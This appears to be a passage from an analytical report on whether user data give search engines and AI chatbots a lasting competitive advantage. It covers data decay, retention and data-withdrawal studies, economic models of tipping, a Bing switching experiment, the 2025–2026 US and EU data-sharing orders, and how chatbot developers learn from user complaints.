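The two advantages can still reinforce each other. Someone who stays because the service suits them keeps supplying clicks, and if Schaefer and Sapi are right, those clicks help other users more because they come from a user with a long history. They therefore think the benefits of locking in customers could be substantial.

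The European Union's data protection law already lets people take their personal data to another provider. Doing so could remove their switching cost, because the new service would not have to start without data about them. But Schaefer and Sapi argue that an entrant would get much of the benefit only if most of the people who switched brought their histories along. The new service can use one person's history to personalise results for that person, but it needs many people's histories to learn which results suit which kinds of people. Each person has little reason to transfer their history, because most of the benefit from that learning goes to other users.

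## How long a data advantage lasts

A person who switches search engines can rebuild a useful history in a few months, but a new company may face a rival that has been collecting data for twenty years. How much that head start matters depends on how quickly the data go out of date. Clicks from 2015 on results for "best phone" don't help anyone choose a phone today, but those on results for appendicitis symptoms may still help a search engine find good pages.

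A firm's stock of data is what it has already collected, and its flow is the new data that arrive each month or year. A firm gets a large stock by being old and a large flow by having many users now. Google has both, but they are separate advantages, and they change very differently as data age.

### Why old data stop piling up

Suppose a firm collects 100 units of usage data a year, and data lose half their value each year. After one year it has 100 units. A year later those are worth 50, and the firm has collected 100 more, so it has 150. The next totals are 175, 187.5 and 193.75. The stock never passes 200 units, because at that size it would lose as much to ageing each year as the firm collects.

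In general, the useful stock after *t* years is

*S* = *F* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*) / *d*

where *F* is the yearly flow and *d* is the share of their value that data lose each year. The stock approaches *F*/*d*. Without ageing it would be *F* × *t*, which grows for ever.

The next table compares an old firm that has reached its limit with two newcomers. One attracts as much use as the old firm and the other a tenth as much.

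| Years since the newcomers started | Old firm | Newcomer with equal use | Newcomer with a tenth of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 15 |
| 3 | 200 | 175 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 194 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

After three years, the newcomer with equal usage has 87.5% of the old firm's useful data, even if the old firm started decades earlier. The smaller newcomer never has more than a tenth. As data ages, the old firm therefore loses the advantage of having started first but keeps the advantage of having more users.

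Ageing also stops a small firm from catching up by collecting data for longer. If data never aged, a firm that collected 10 units a year would have 200 after 20 years. If that were enough to make the product work well, the larger firm's extra data would no longer matter much. With ageing, the small firm never has more than 20 units of useful data.

The old firm's stock of useful data can still grow if use of its product grows. If use rises by 40% a year, the stock eventually rises by 40% a year too, but no faster. Time alone can't make a data lead compound, so the firm has to keep winning users.

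Ignoring data past a certain age has a similar effect to data losing value gradually. Google's Navboost uses the last 13 months of clicks, so a rival with equal traffic would have as many usable clicks as Google after 13 months.

### How fast text loses its value

The one-year half-life in the example is invented, and real rates vary. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) measured how well text from Reddit posts helps a model predict the next word in later conversations, and found that text on some topics goes out of date faster than text on others.

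In related work, members of the same group trained models on text from different periods and compared their accuracy. They found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text was as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

If text loses value at a steady rate, it loses about 9.4% each year, or half in seven years. A firm's useful stock then levels off at the equivalent of nearly 11 years of new data. A newcomer with equal use would need seven years to reach half the established firm's stock and 23 years to reach 90% of it. If text lost half its value every year, the newcomer would reach 90% in a little over three years.

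Even if the head start in data lasts, a newcomer with half the incumbent's useful data might have a product that is nearly as good. On the curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted to Bing's logs, going from 100 to 200 searches for a query adds only about half a percentage point to the click-through rate.

Valavi and colleagues conclude that where data lose value quickly, a continuing flow of new data is worth more than a stock of old data. In such a market, an incumbent's archive gives it little protection from a newcomer with plenty of recent data, though its current users still protect it. An archive can also do harm if the software treats old records as current. For example, five years of clicks on a popular restaurant's website will keep the site at the top of the search results after the restaurant has closed.

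Search clicks probably lose half their value in less than seven years. Grammar and common words hardly change in that time, so old text is still very useful for training a model to handle new text, but a click on a page that no longer exists is of little use to a search engine.

### When search engines shortened their logs

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tried to measure the value of old search data directly, using three changes in how long companies kept their logs. European privacy regulators had pressed search engines to keep data for less time. In December 2008 Yahoo announced a cut from 13 months to 3, and in January 2010 Microsoft announced a cut from 18 months to 6 for Bing. In April 2011 Yahoo increased its retention period from 3 months to 18. Chiou and Tucker use this increase only as an extra check, because Yahoo made it for competitive reasons.

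The study used traffic data from Experian Hitwise, a company that tracked which websites people visited, because its researchers had no access to the engines' click records. The data list the 20 sites that British users most often went to each week after Google, Yahoo or Bing. Someone who leaves Bing for another search site probably wasn't satisfied with Bing's results, so a rise in this traffic would suggest that the results had got worse. The average search site on the list received 0.85% of an engine's outgoing traffic.

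Chiou and Tucker compared the engine that changed its policy with the two that didn't, so that an equal rise in traffic to search sites from all three wouldn't count as an effect of the policy. The next table shows their estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from their standard errors. After a cut in data retention, a positive number would mean worse search results.

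| Announced change | 2-month window | 4-month window | 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 18 months to 6 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | −0.04 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.27 |
| Yahoo, 13 months to 3 | −0.01 ± 0.24 | −0.12 ± 0.38 | −0.17 ± 0.45 |
| Yahoo, 3 months to 18 | +0.01 ± 0.24 | +0.06 ± 0.22 | +0.07 ± 0.20 |

None of these estimates differs reliably from zero. Chiou and Tucker conclude that historical data confer less of an advantage than people sometimes suppose.

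The margins of error are too wide to support that conclusion. Only the first Bing estimate is fairly precise, and it rules out a rise of more than about 3% in traffic to the average search site. The first estimate for Yahoo's cut is consistent with a rise of about 25%.

A rough calculation suggests that the study would probably have found no effect even if the Bing estimate by Allcott and colleagues is exactly right. If Yahoo really had lost ten of its 13 months of data, it would have had a little under a quarter as much as before, which is about the gap between Bing and Google in their calculation. By their estimate, losing that much data would lower the click-through rate by 1.3 percentage points, raising the share of searches without a click on the top link from 75.2% to 76.5%, an increase of 1.7%. If traffic to other search sites rose by the same proportion, the average would go from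 0.85% to about 0.865%. The margin of error for Yahoo is 16 times as large as that change.

The measure is also a poor guide to rare queries. If people type a query once a month, a 13-month log holds 13 records of it and a 3-month log holds 3. Any harm from shorter retention should fall mainly on such queries, but the traffic data combine all searches and miss people who give up. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may not pick up subtle changes in quality.

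They suggest that old data may be of little use because so many searches are new. According to a 2008 Google document, 20% of the searches the company received each day were ones it had not received in the previous 90 days. But that figure could equally support keeping older logs, since a 13-month log would contain some of those queries and a 90-day log would contain none.

### What the companies actually deleted

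An even bigger problem is that the companies seem to have kept most of the data that a ranking algorithm needs. The Register's *Yahoo! mocks Google Privacy Theatre* (2008) reports that Yahoo planned, after 90 days, to delete the last part of the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), scramble account and cookie identifiers, and filter personal details such as credit card numbers out of the queries. According to *Yahoo Adopts New Search Engine Retention Policy*, Yahoo would keep the pages people viewed, the times and a persistent cookie identifier indefinitely.

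Yahoo later decided to delete the whole IP address, but the Article 29 Working Party (2010), the group of European privacy regulators that had asked for shorter retention, told the company that partial deletion was not true anonymisation. Incomplete anonymisation was bad for privacy but good for search quality. An engine can learn that people who type "tv picture looks weird" prefer the third link without knowing who they are. Removing identifiers mainly threatens personalisation, which could partly continue if the scrambled identifiers still linked one person's searches.

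Bing's change was smaller still. Microsoft announced that it would delete IP addresses after six months instead of 18 and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. Cookie identifiers, which it had already separated from people's accounts, would stay in the logs for 18 months.

The study's timing is also wrong. Its longest window is six months, but Microsoft planned to introduce its change over the next 12 to 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy* (2008) reported that Yahoo's 90-day rule would start the month after the announcement but would not cover all its services until mid-2010. Out-Law News reported that in 2011 Yahoo planned to spend four to six weeks notifying users and then wait another 30 days before keeping logs for longer, so nothing would have changed in the first two months. Even after six months, Yahoo could have had only about seven months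 of full logs, because it could not restore the identifiers it had already removed.

The study found no visible harm within a few months of search engines announcing weaker identifiers in old logs. It provides very little evidence about how fast clicks lose their value, because the engines probably still had them.

Yahoo's reversal is weak evidence that older data were worth something to it. In 2008 it promoted the three-month limit as a way to stand out from its competitors. By 2011 it said it had to keep pace with them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to keep records of users' search engine queries* (2011). Chiou and Tucker quote a Yahoo executive who said the company needed more data on user behaviour to personalise its services. That explanation fits a policy about identifiers, but companies also keep data they never find a use for.

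Chiou and Tucker had no funding for this study. Tucker had received funding for other research from Google and the advertising group WPP, among others. Google would benefit if regulators believed that old data matter little. Chiou and Tucker report all their standard errors, so readers can see how imprecise the estimates are.

### Cutting off a smaller rival

A better way to measure how long an advantage lasts is to cut off a smaller firm's access to a large rival's data and see how fast the smaller firm recovers using its own. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) did this in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, the Chinese experiment that Klein and colleagues describe. They worked with a technology company whose mobile app includes a search engine.

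The experiment concerned search suggestions, the list of up to about ten phrases that appears when someone starts typing. If a user types "covid", the software picks about 100 candidate phrases from the company's own collection, mainly by popularity. It also sends the query, without the user's search history, to a leading Chinese search engine, which returns its own candidates for a fee. A ranking algorithm then estimates how likely the user is to click each candidate and shows the top-ranked ones.

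From 17 May to 1 September 2021, about 1.2 million randomly chosen users stopped getting the leader's suggestions, while another 1.2 million continued to get them. The ranking algorithm was the same for both groups, and the app did not show users where a suggestion came from.

Over the 108 days, users without the leader's suggestions clicked 4.6% less often on the suggestion lists they saw. They also used the ordinary search button 5.7% more, presumably because their suggestions were less helpful. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% drop in clicks on suggestions lowers clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so a 4.6% drop would lower them by about 0.9%.

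During the experiment, the loss shrank from between 8.1% and 9% in the first three weeks to between 3.6% and 4.5% in the last three or four. Over about 16 weeks, the company closed roughly half the gap without help from the leader.

Lei and colleagues argue that the company's software learned from its own data. When the leader's phrases fill much of the list, users click on those, and the company gets little information about its own candidates. It can't easily learn from the leader's phrases because it receives only the finished phrases, without the underlying data needed to train on them. Once those phrases are gone, every click is on one of the company's own candidates and helps it choose better next time.

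They tested this with detailed records for about 23,500 users, starting in late June because the company had not kept earlier ones. If the software was learning across users, the leader's help should matter less for queries with more earlier searches. For a query that few other users had entered, losing the leader's suggestions lowered the click-through rate by about 0.44 percentage points. Their equation implies that 100 earlier searches by other people would reduce that loss to about 0.26 points (assuming natural logarithms). This is evidence of across-user learning, but the estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Common queries might also have depended less on the leader from the start.

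The apparent effect of a user's own history is much larger. The loss was 1.71 points for queries new to the user and 0.26 for queries the user had entered before. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average loss of 0.30 points, because together they imply that roughly 97% of searches were repeats. The published results also include no separate term for repeated queries in the control group. If the regression left it out, the estimate may partly reflect users' general tendency to click more on familiar suggestions.

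### Other reasons the gap might have shrunk

Lei and colleagues consider four other explanations. One is that the leader's suggestions became less useful over time, even to the people who still got them. If so, the click-through rate in the control group should have flattened out, and they found no clear sign that it did. This is weak evidence, because 16 weekly averages may be too few to show a slight flattening.

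The loss also shrank among people who were using the search bar for the first time since the experiment began, so users getting used to worse suggestions can't be the only reason it shrank.

The number of searches did not differ significantly between the two groups in any week, as it might have if dissatisfied users had stopped searching and left behind those who didn't mind.

Finally, the software serving one group might have learned from the other group's data. The company kept the two sets of data separate to prevent this. Such leakage would also have made the two groups' suggestions more alike, but for the most common queries they became less alike over time.

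These checks don't fully account for changes in who was searching. People who search every day join such an experiment in its first week, while those who join in the fifteenth week are mostly occasional users. An earlier draft, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), reports a loss of 6.3% among heavy users and 3.5% among light users. The shrinking loss among newcomers could therefore partly reflect a shift from heavy to light users. That shift probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the 8% to 9% loss in the first weeks was larger than the figure for either group, and the loss also shrank among returning users.

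### Why a short trial misleads

If the experiment had stopped after three weeks, the leader's help would have appeared about twice as valuable as it did by the end. A short trial measures how much a firm has come to depend on its rival's data. Competition depends more on how far behind the firm would be after it had time to adapt.

The researchers also ran a one-day trial on about 250,000 other users in July. Removing the leader's suggestions reduced clicks by 6.4%, while the loss in the long experiment had fallen to about 4.9% by around the same time. One would expect this difference if the software in the long experiment had adapted to the leader's absence over the previous weeks, though the two trials involved different users.

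The software in the Cliqz and Alibaba experiments also had no time to adapt, but nobody knows whether these experiments too overstate the lasting disadvantage by a factor of about two.

Even the 16-week figure may be too high, because the company kept the groups separate by letting the cut-off group's software learn only from that group's 1.2 million users. The suggestions had about 100 million monthly users in all, so the company would have collected its own data roughly 80 times as fast if it had dropped the leader altogether.

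But suggesting a phrase is easier than ranking web pages, so recovery might be slower in the main part of a search engine.

The experiment can't show why a loss of about 4% remained at the end. If the leader's stock of old data caused it, the company could expect to close the gap by waiting. If the cause was the leader's larger flow of new data, which would let the leader notice sooner when people start searching for something new, the gap would last as long as the leader had more users.

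## Whether better results win more users

If a leading firm's data advantage lasts only while it has more users than its rivals, the firm must keep those users to stay ahead. In a data network effect, it keeps them by offering better results, because people choose the better product. Two economic models of competition over data assume that people choose this way, but they reach very different conclusions about who ends up with the market. A field experiment with Google and Bing users has tested the assumption.

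### When data make improvement cheaper

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two firms that take turns to improve their products. Improving quality by *x* costs a firm

*c* = *γx*²/2 + *αx*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is its market share in the previous period, *γ* is the general difficulty of innovation and *α* is the importance of user data. Suppose *α* is 0.5. The second term then adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit of quality for a firm with 80% of the market, and 0.4 for a firm with 20%. The larger firm improves more cheaply, which brings it more users, which makes its next improvement cheaper still.

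In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market shares of two firms depend only on the gap in quality between them. With no gap, each firm has half the market, and with a gap of one unit, the better firm has all of it. They prove that one firm comes to dominate from almost any starting gap if the competition lasts long enough.

How long that takes depends heavily on *α*. With *n* periods still to go, the range of starting gaps from which both firms always keep some customers is no wider than

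2 / (1 + *α*/(2*γ*))^(*n*/2)

If *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 1, this limit falls to a tenth of the full range in about 21 periods. If *α* is 0.01, it takes about 920 periods. The formula gives a maximum, so a market might tip sooner, but a loop that is certain to produce a monopoly in theory could still be too slow to matter.

Once the market has tipped, both firms largely stop innovating. The loser knows that the leader can match any improvement at a lower cost, so it gives up, and the leader then has little reason to invest in improvements either. Requiring the leader to share its data would give both firms the same costs and so remove the cause of the tipping. According to Prüfer and Schottmüller, the leader would not innovate less as a result, though overall welfare could rise or fall.

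These conclusions depend on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were a limit, the smaller firm would start to catch up once the leader came close to it. In the model, users also respond immediately to any difference in quality, so nobody stays with a worse search engine out of habit or because it came with their browser.

### When an entrant can buy its way in

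In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms compete on price and learn automatically from whoever buys their product. The product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without learning, *N* is the number of periods the firm has served the market, and *f* is the firm's learning curve, which eventually stops rising.

Suppose an incumbent's product is worth 10 without learning and 15 after the firm has learned all it can. An entrant's product is also worth 10, but its better technology would raise that to 18 after a year of serving the market. To match the incumbent in the first year, the entrant must sell at 5 below cost. After that, its product is better by 3 every year. If money a year from now is worth 90% of money today, those gains are worth 27 today. That is more than the loss of 5, so the entrant takes the market despite starting with no data. An entrant whose product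 could never be worth more than 14 would have no reason to enter.

Which firm wins therefore depends on how much data each firm has and how much it can eventually get out of that data. With across-user learning, a firm that wins one period also wins all the later ones. The condition for winning is the same with within-user learning, but the winner makes less profit. Each customer knows that building up a record with the losing firm would give them a better alternative later, so the winner has to charge less to keep them.

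When a product learns both from each user's own history and from all its users together, people also have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. Someone whose history will tie them to a search engine wants one that many other people will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this, even though switching to Bing is free. But they argue in their Oxera article on policy that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects.

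Search is already free, so an entrant can't cut its price. It can pay people instead, as Microsoft does by letting people who search with Bing earn rewards worth up to $10 a month.

Hagiu and Wright are more doubtful than Prüfer and Schottmüller about making firms share data. They find that customers generally benefit when the losing firm learns more. But a firm that expects to have to share its data has less reason to sell at a loss to win customers, so customers could end up worse off. The models differ partly because firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model choose how much to invest in quality, while firms in Hagiu and Wright's choose prices and learn without investing.

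Customers in Hagiu and Wright's model know exactly how good each product is, even one they have never used. This is a strong assumption for search engines, which most people never compare.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran their field experiment for the same paper as their analysis of Bing's logs. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis included 1,461 of them. Most of the others had searched too little, used their search engines inconsistently or dropped out. About 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google.

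The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Group | Treatment | Bing's share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Had to choose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | 1.9% afterwards |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no later reminder | 73% during the two days, 40% after four weeks |
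| Paid switch | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose again | 60% during the two weeks, 22% at the end of the study |

Hardly anyone left Google when they had to choose a search engine, so the effort of changing a setting doesn't explain why they stayed. But many had only a weak preference. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it 31% of the group's searches, compared with 64% for $10 and 74% for $25.

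After the two weeks, a third of the people who had accepted the money and used Bing kept using it without further payment. When the researchers asked some of them why, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it. The researchers' simulations give nearly the same market shares under either explanation.

The people whose default changed for two days never had to choose again, and far more of them were still using Bing a month later. In the exit survey, 42% of those who had stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing. Defaults therefore keep inattentive people on their current search engine and also determine which search engine people get to know.

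The data loop depends on better results attracting users, but if people judge a search engine they don't use by its reputation, its owner can improve the results without attracting anyone. Before the experiment, Google users rated the relevance of Bing's links far below Google's. Their opinion of Bing's links rose after they used the normal version of Bing, but not after they used one the researchers had deliberately made worse.

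### Making Bing worse

To measure how much people care about better results, the researchers made Bing's results worse for about half of the Google users who were offered $10. The browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary links on each page. Among people who accepted the offer, the click-through rate on the top link fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24%, and they rated Bing lower.

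When these people chose a search engine again after two weeks, Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who had seen the normal results. The margin of error is almost 6 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a drop of as much as 9 points.

Even 9 points would be a modest response to such a drastic change. On the Bing-log curve, having as much data as Google would raise Bing's click-through rate by 1.3 points, about a twelfth of the drop caused by the reversal. If users respond in proportion, Bing would gain about 0.3 points of market share among people who had recently tried it, and about 0.8 at most.

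Google seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own users. Allcott and colleagues quote the 2024 court ruling, which describes internal experiments suggesting that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

However, reversing the links only partly imitates having less data. Users can still find the page that used to come first by scrolling down, whereas a search engine that lacks data on a rare query may not show the right page at all, as often happened when Cliqz had little data. People might put up with scrolling for two weeks but still leave a search engine that repeatedly fails to find what they need. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the order of results than about missing results.

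### Simulated market shares

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of how Americans choose between Google and Bing on desktop computers. In the model, 34% of people never reconsider their default search engine. People would pay less than a cent to avoid the effort of switching, but the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks.

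The researchers then combined this with the learning curve from Bing's logs to simulate the whole loop.

| Simulated change | Google's market share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but inertia remains | 79.7% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are and chooses freely | 75.7% |
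| The same, and Bing gets Google's data | 75.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% |

Sharing Google's data with Bing would barely change Google's market share, because it would improve Bing only a little and most Google users would never learn of the improvement. Removing people's misperceptions and inertia would lower Google's share by 13 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would lower it by 39 points, but many people would then be stuck with a search engine they dislike, a loss that the researchers value at $73 per person per year. Having people use Bing for two weeks and then choose a search engine would lower Google's share by about 15 points and leave users no worse off on average.

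The UK's competition authority has described a "catch 22", in which measures to help people switch search engines will not work well until rivals have enough data to improve their results. The simulations give little support to this, at least for Bing. When everyone is informed and chooses freely, giving Bing Google's data as well lowers Google's share by only another 0.1 percentage points.

### A loop gain of about 0.01

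The simulations also provide an estimate of the loop gain, *g*, which is the number of further users each added user brings in. Allcott and colleagues simulated each change with and without the feedback from data, and found that feedback increased the effects on market share by only about 1%. Since the loop multiplies an initial gain by 1/(1 − *g*), *g* is about 0.01. A firm that gained 10 percentage points of market share for some other reason would gain about 0.1 points more from the feedback.

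How strongly users respond to quality is uncertain, so the researchers repeated the simulations with the strongest response consistent with their data. Google then loses 13.6 points when misperceptions and inertia are removed, compared with 13.1 without any feedback, so *g* is about 0.04.

A rough calculation without their model gives similar figures. Suppose Bing's market share rises by a tenth, from 11.1% to 12.2%. On the fitted curve, a tenth more data raises its click-through rate by about 0.08 points. In the experiment, each point of click-through rate changed market share by about 0.22 points, so the better results would add another 0.018 points to Bing's share. Dividing that by the initial rise of 1.11 points gives a loop gain of 0.016. Using the largest effect consistent with the experiment, the loop gain is about 0.04.

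Both methods use the curve from the Bing logs, which leaves out most of what a search engine learns from clicks in general. If the true benefit of data were five times as large as the curve shows, the upper estimate would rise to about 0.2, and an initial gain of 10 points would become 12.5. The benefit would have to be about 25 times as large for the loop to sustain itself.

The loop could be stronger for a smaller search engine. On phones, Bing received only 1.3% of queries in the figures from the US trial. A 10% increase in use would therefore add only 0.13 percentage points to its market share, but on a logarithmic curve it would improve Bing's results by about as much as a 10% increase does on desktops. If that improvement still raised Bing's share by 0.018 points, the loop gain would be about 0.14, or up to 0.37 with the strongest response. These figures are probably too high, because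 they assume that everyone responds like the people who had just spent two weeks using Bing. If only people who already know Bing notice that it has improved, the same improvement would win fewer users for a smaller engine, and the loop gain might be no higher than on desktops.

### The case for sharing data anyway

Allcott and colleagues regard both their simulations of data feedback and the underlying curve, estimated from Bing logs, as speculative. The experiment covered only desktop computers, where changing search engines may be easier than on phones. It lasted two months, and its participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general. The model also leaves out word of mouth, which could bring more people to an improved engine, and any response by Google. The researchers expect Google to act to protect its advantage, which would make data sharing even less effective.

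A larger limitation is that the simulations model Bing, which already has a great deal of data. The Cliqz experiment suggests that a tiny search engine would gain much more from extra data, especially on rare queries. The founders of a new engine also have to persuade investors and browser makers that it will be good enough, and shared data might help with that long before it changed anyone's market share. Neither study measures whether data sharing would lead more firms to enter the market.

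The simulations also hold each company's investment fixed, so they can't test Prüfer and Schottmüller's argument that sharing data would restore the incentive to innovate. In *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets*, Prüfer treats these markets' natural tendency towards monopoly as the problem that sharing has to solve. If two firms with equal data would both invest much more, users could benefit even if Google kept most of the market.

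But the experiment weakens this argument too. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, firms innovate because a better product wins customers immediately. If real users barely respond to better results, neither firm gains much by innovating, even with equal data. Helping people discover which engine they prefer might encourage innovation more than sharing data would, because quality would then have more influence on their choice.

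### The American order

Judge Mehta's September 2025 order requires Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and the user data behind some of its ranking systems, including RankEmbed. The order does not cover advertising data. He also let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to offer its search engine, as long as the deals are not exclusive.

Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google monopolised search but reverse the decision on sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). If the simulations are roughly right, defaults affect market shares far more than data do, so the enforcers are concentrating on the more important issue. Google maintains that it won by competing on the merits and that doing so never breaks antitrust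 law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

In May 2026, Google failed to get a stay that would have postponed data sharing until after the appeal. Google and the Justice Department have jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google also objects that the measures enforcers have proposed for carrying out the existing order go beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

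### The European order

Article 6(11) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, deals with the same issue. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision under this article requiring Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines. The decision takes effect in January 2027, according to Davison (2026) in *Europe requires Google to share data*. AI chatbots that can search the web also qualify to receive the data, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

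The rare queries that a small engine most needs are also the ones most likely to identify the person who typed them. Google fought to leave more than 90% of distinct queries out of the data it shares with rivals, and lost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. The records will include the searcher's location by NUTS 3 region, the smallest of the EU's standard statistical areas, which should help with queries such as "best restaurants near me".

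Google has appealed the European Commission's requirement under the Digital Markets Act that it share search data, complaining that the decision forces it to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026). In a May letter to the Commission about the draft measures, the European Data Protection Board was broadly constructive, but it asked the Commission to evaluate how the measures work in practice and to monitor them closely (Talus, 2026).

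### What the orders could test

These orders could produce much better evidence than the existing studies because they would give search engines data they have never had, whereas the Cliqz experiment took data away.

The best test would be for a rival to use the shared data in its results for a random half of its users, then measure whether the results improved and whether people searched more or stayed longer. An improvement in quality would be easy to detect. If the shared data raised the click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, about 17,000 searches in each group would usually be enough, or somewhat more because one person's searches resemble each other. A gain in loyalty would be much harder to detect. If a third of new users normally stay and better results raise that share by 0.3 percentage points, the test would need roughly 400,000 people in each group. Allcott and colleagues had 1,461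 people in their whole analysis, too few to detect an effect that small.

Daily records would also let a rival test how quickly click data goes out of date. It could rank results for the same queries using data from yesterday, last month and last year, then compare the rankings. It could measure how much of the benefit comes from rare queries by withholding them from one version of its ranking software.

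Researchers who cannot run experiments on a search engine could compare Austria with German-speaking Switzerland, which is outside the EU. If a rival uses the European data only for its results in the EU, its results should improve more in Austria. The comparison would be less reliable than a randomised test, because the rival might also advertise more in one country or sign a deal with a phone maker there. It would work best if the researchers recorded the quality of the results in both countries before January 2027.

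The American data could fill another gap, because they would include searches on phones. Anonymised records would be less useful for studying personalisation, because they probably wouldn't show which searches came from the same person.

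## What AI systems have learned from their users

Search companies have to infer from clicks whether their results were good, but chatbot users often type out what was wrong with an answer. Someone who gets a chart without labels may ask for them, and the developer can learn from that request both what failed and how to fix it. This could make the data from each chatbot user more useful than the clicks from each search user.

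A language model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text before anyone uses it. The competitive advantage from user data depends on how much users' conversations add to that, and whether the improvement extends beyond the kinds of request those users make.

### From a conversation to a trained model

Developers train chatbots in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Data from users can enter at either of the last two stages.

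The simplest way to use the data is to select conversations for further training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety concerns, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix so that, for example, no character accounts for more than 3% of the conversations. Meta then has the model generate candidate replies to the remaining user messages, keeps those that score best and trains the next model on them.

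Ratings enter through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict what people will like. When people choose between two answers, A and B, the reward model gives each a score, *r*, and the usual formula turns the scores into a probability:

Chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. If it scores two points more, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. With a thumbs-up button, users judge only one answer, so the reward model estimates the chance that a user will press the button. Like the search systems that generalise, a trained reward model can score answers to questions for which nobody has rated any answers.

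A correction contains more information than a rating. The developer can have the model rewrite its answer to address the user's complaint, then train the model to prefer the new version to the old one.

Developers can also use failures to decide what to work on next. Meta changed the questions it asked its paid annotators as problems appeared in live use, but always asked whether the model had wrongly refused a request or fallen back on a stock phrase. Using failures this way probably takes far less data than the other methods. A few hundred complaints may be enough to reveal a problem, and the developer can then pay people to write examples that fix it.

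Developers can use only the user data that their terms allow. Those terms have commonly protected business customers' data more strictly than consumers' chats, so a developer may learn less from a law firm's use of its model than from a student's.

### Learning from complaints

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tested whether a model could learn from other people's conversations, using WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the chatbot in return for their logs, which shows that a rival without a popular product can get this kind of data.

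Researchers found that about 27% of users' messages in WildChat asked for another attempt and said or implied what should change, while only 1.25% expressed praise. They had a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite its answers in response to those requests, then trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second version, a reward model chose among the model's answers using a summary of each user's past conversations.

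The next table compares these methods with similarly trained versions that ignored the complaints or the histories. The first column of results shows how often an AI judge preferred their answers to ChatGPT's original ones on later requests from WildChat users. The second shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions.

| Training | Users' own requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
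|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites, ignoring complaints | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites, using complaints | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model, ignoring histories | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model, using histories | 51.3% | 77.9% |

On users' own requests, rewriting answers with users' complaints raised the score by 19.5 points, while rewriting them without the complaints raised it by 13.8, so the complaints account for about 6 points. On the general test, the complaints added half a point and users' histories added less than one. Most of the large gain on AlpacaEval came from the reward model, which did nearly as well without any information about individual users.

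The complaints might have helped more if they had been about the answers they were paired with. People had complained about ChatGPT's replies, but Jin and colleagues replaced those replies with Llama's to avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models. Some complaints must therefore have referred to mistakes that Llama had not made.

Filtering out bad prompts and bad rewrites mattered more than anything else in the experiment. Without the filter, learning from complaints improved the score on users' requests by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with it (here the model could also see a summary of the user's preferences). Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This gives a developer a reason to want many users, but a thousand is very few for a chatbot company.

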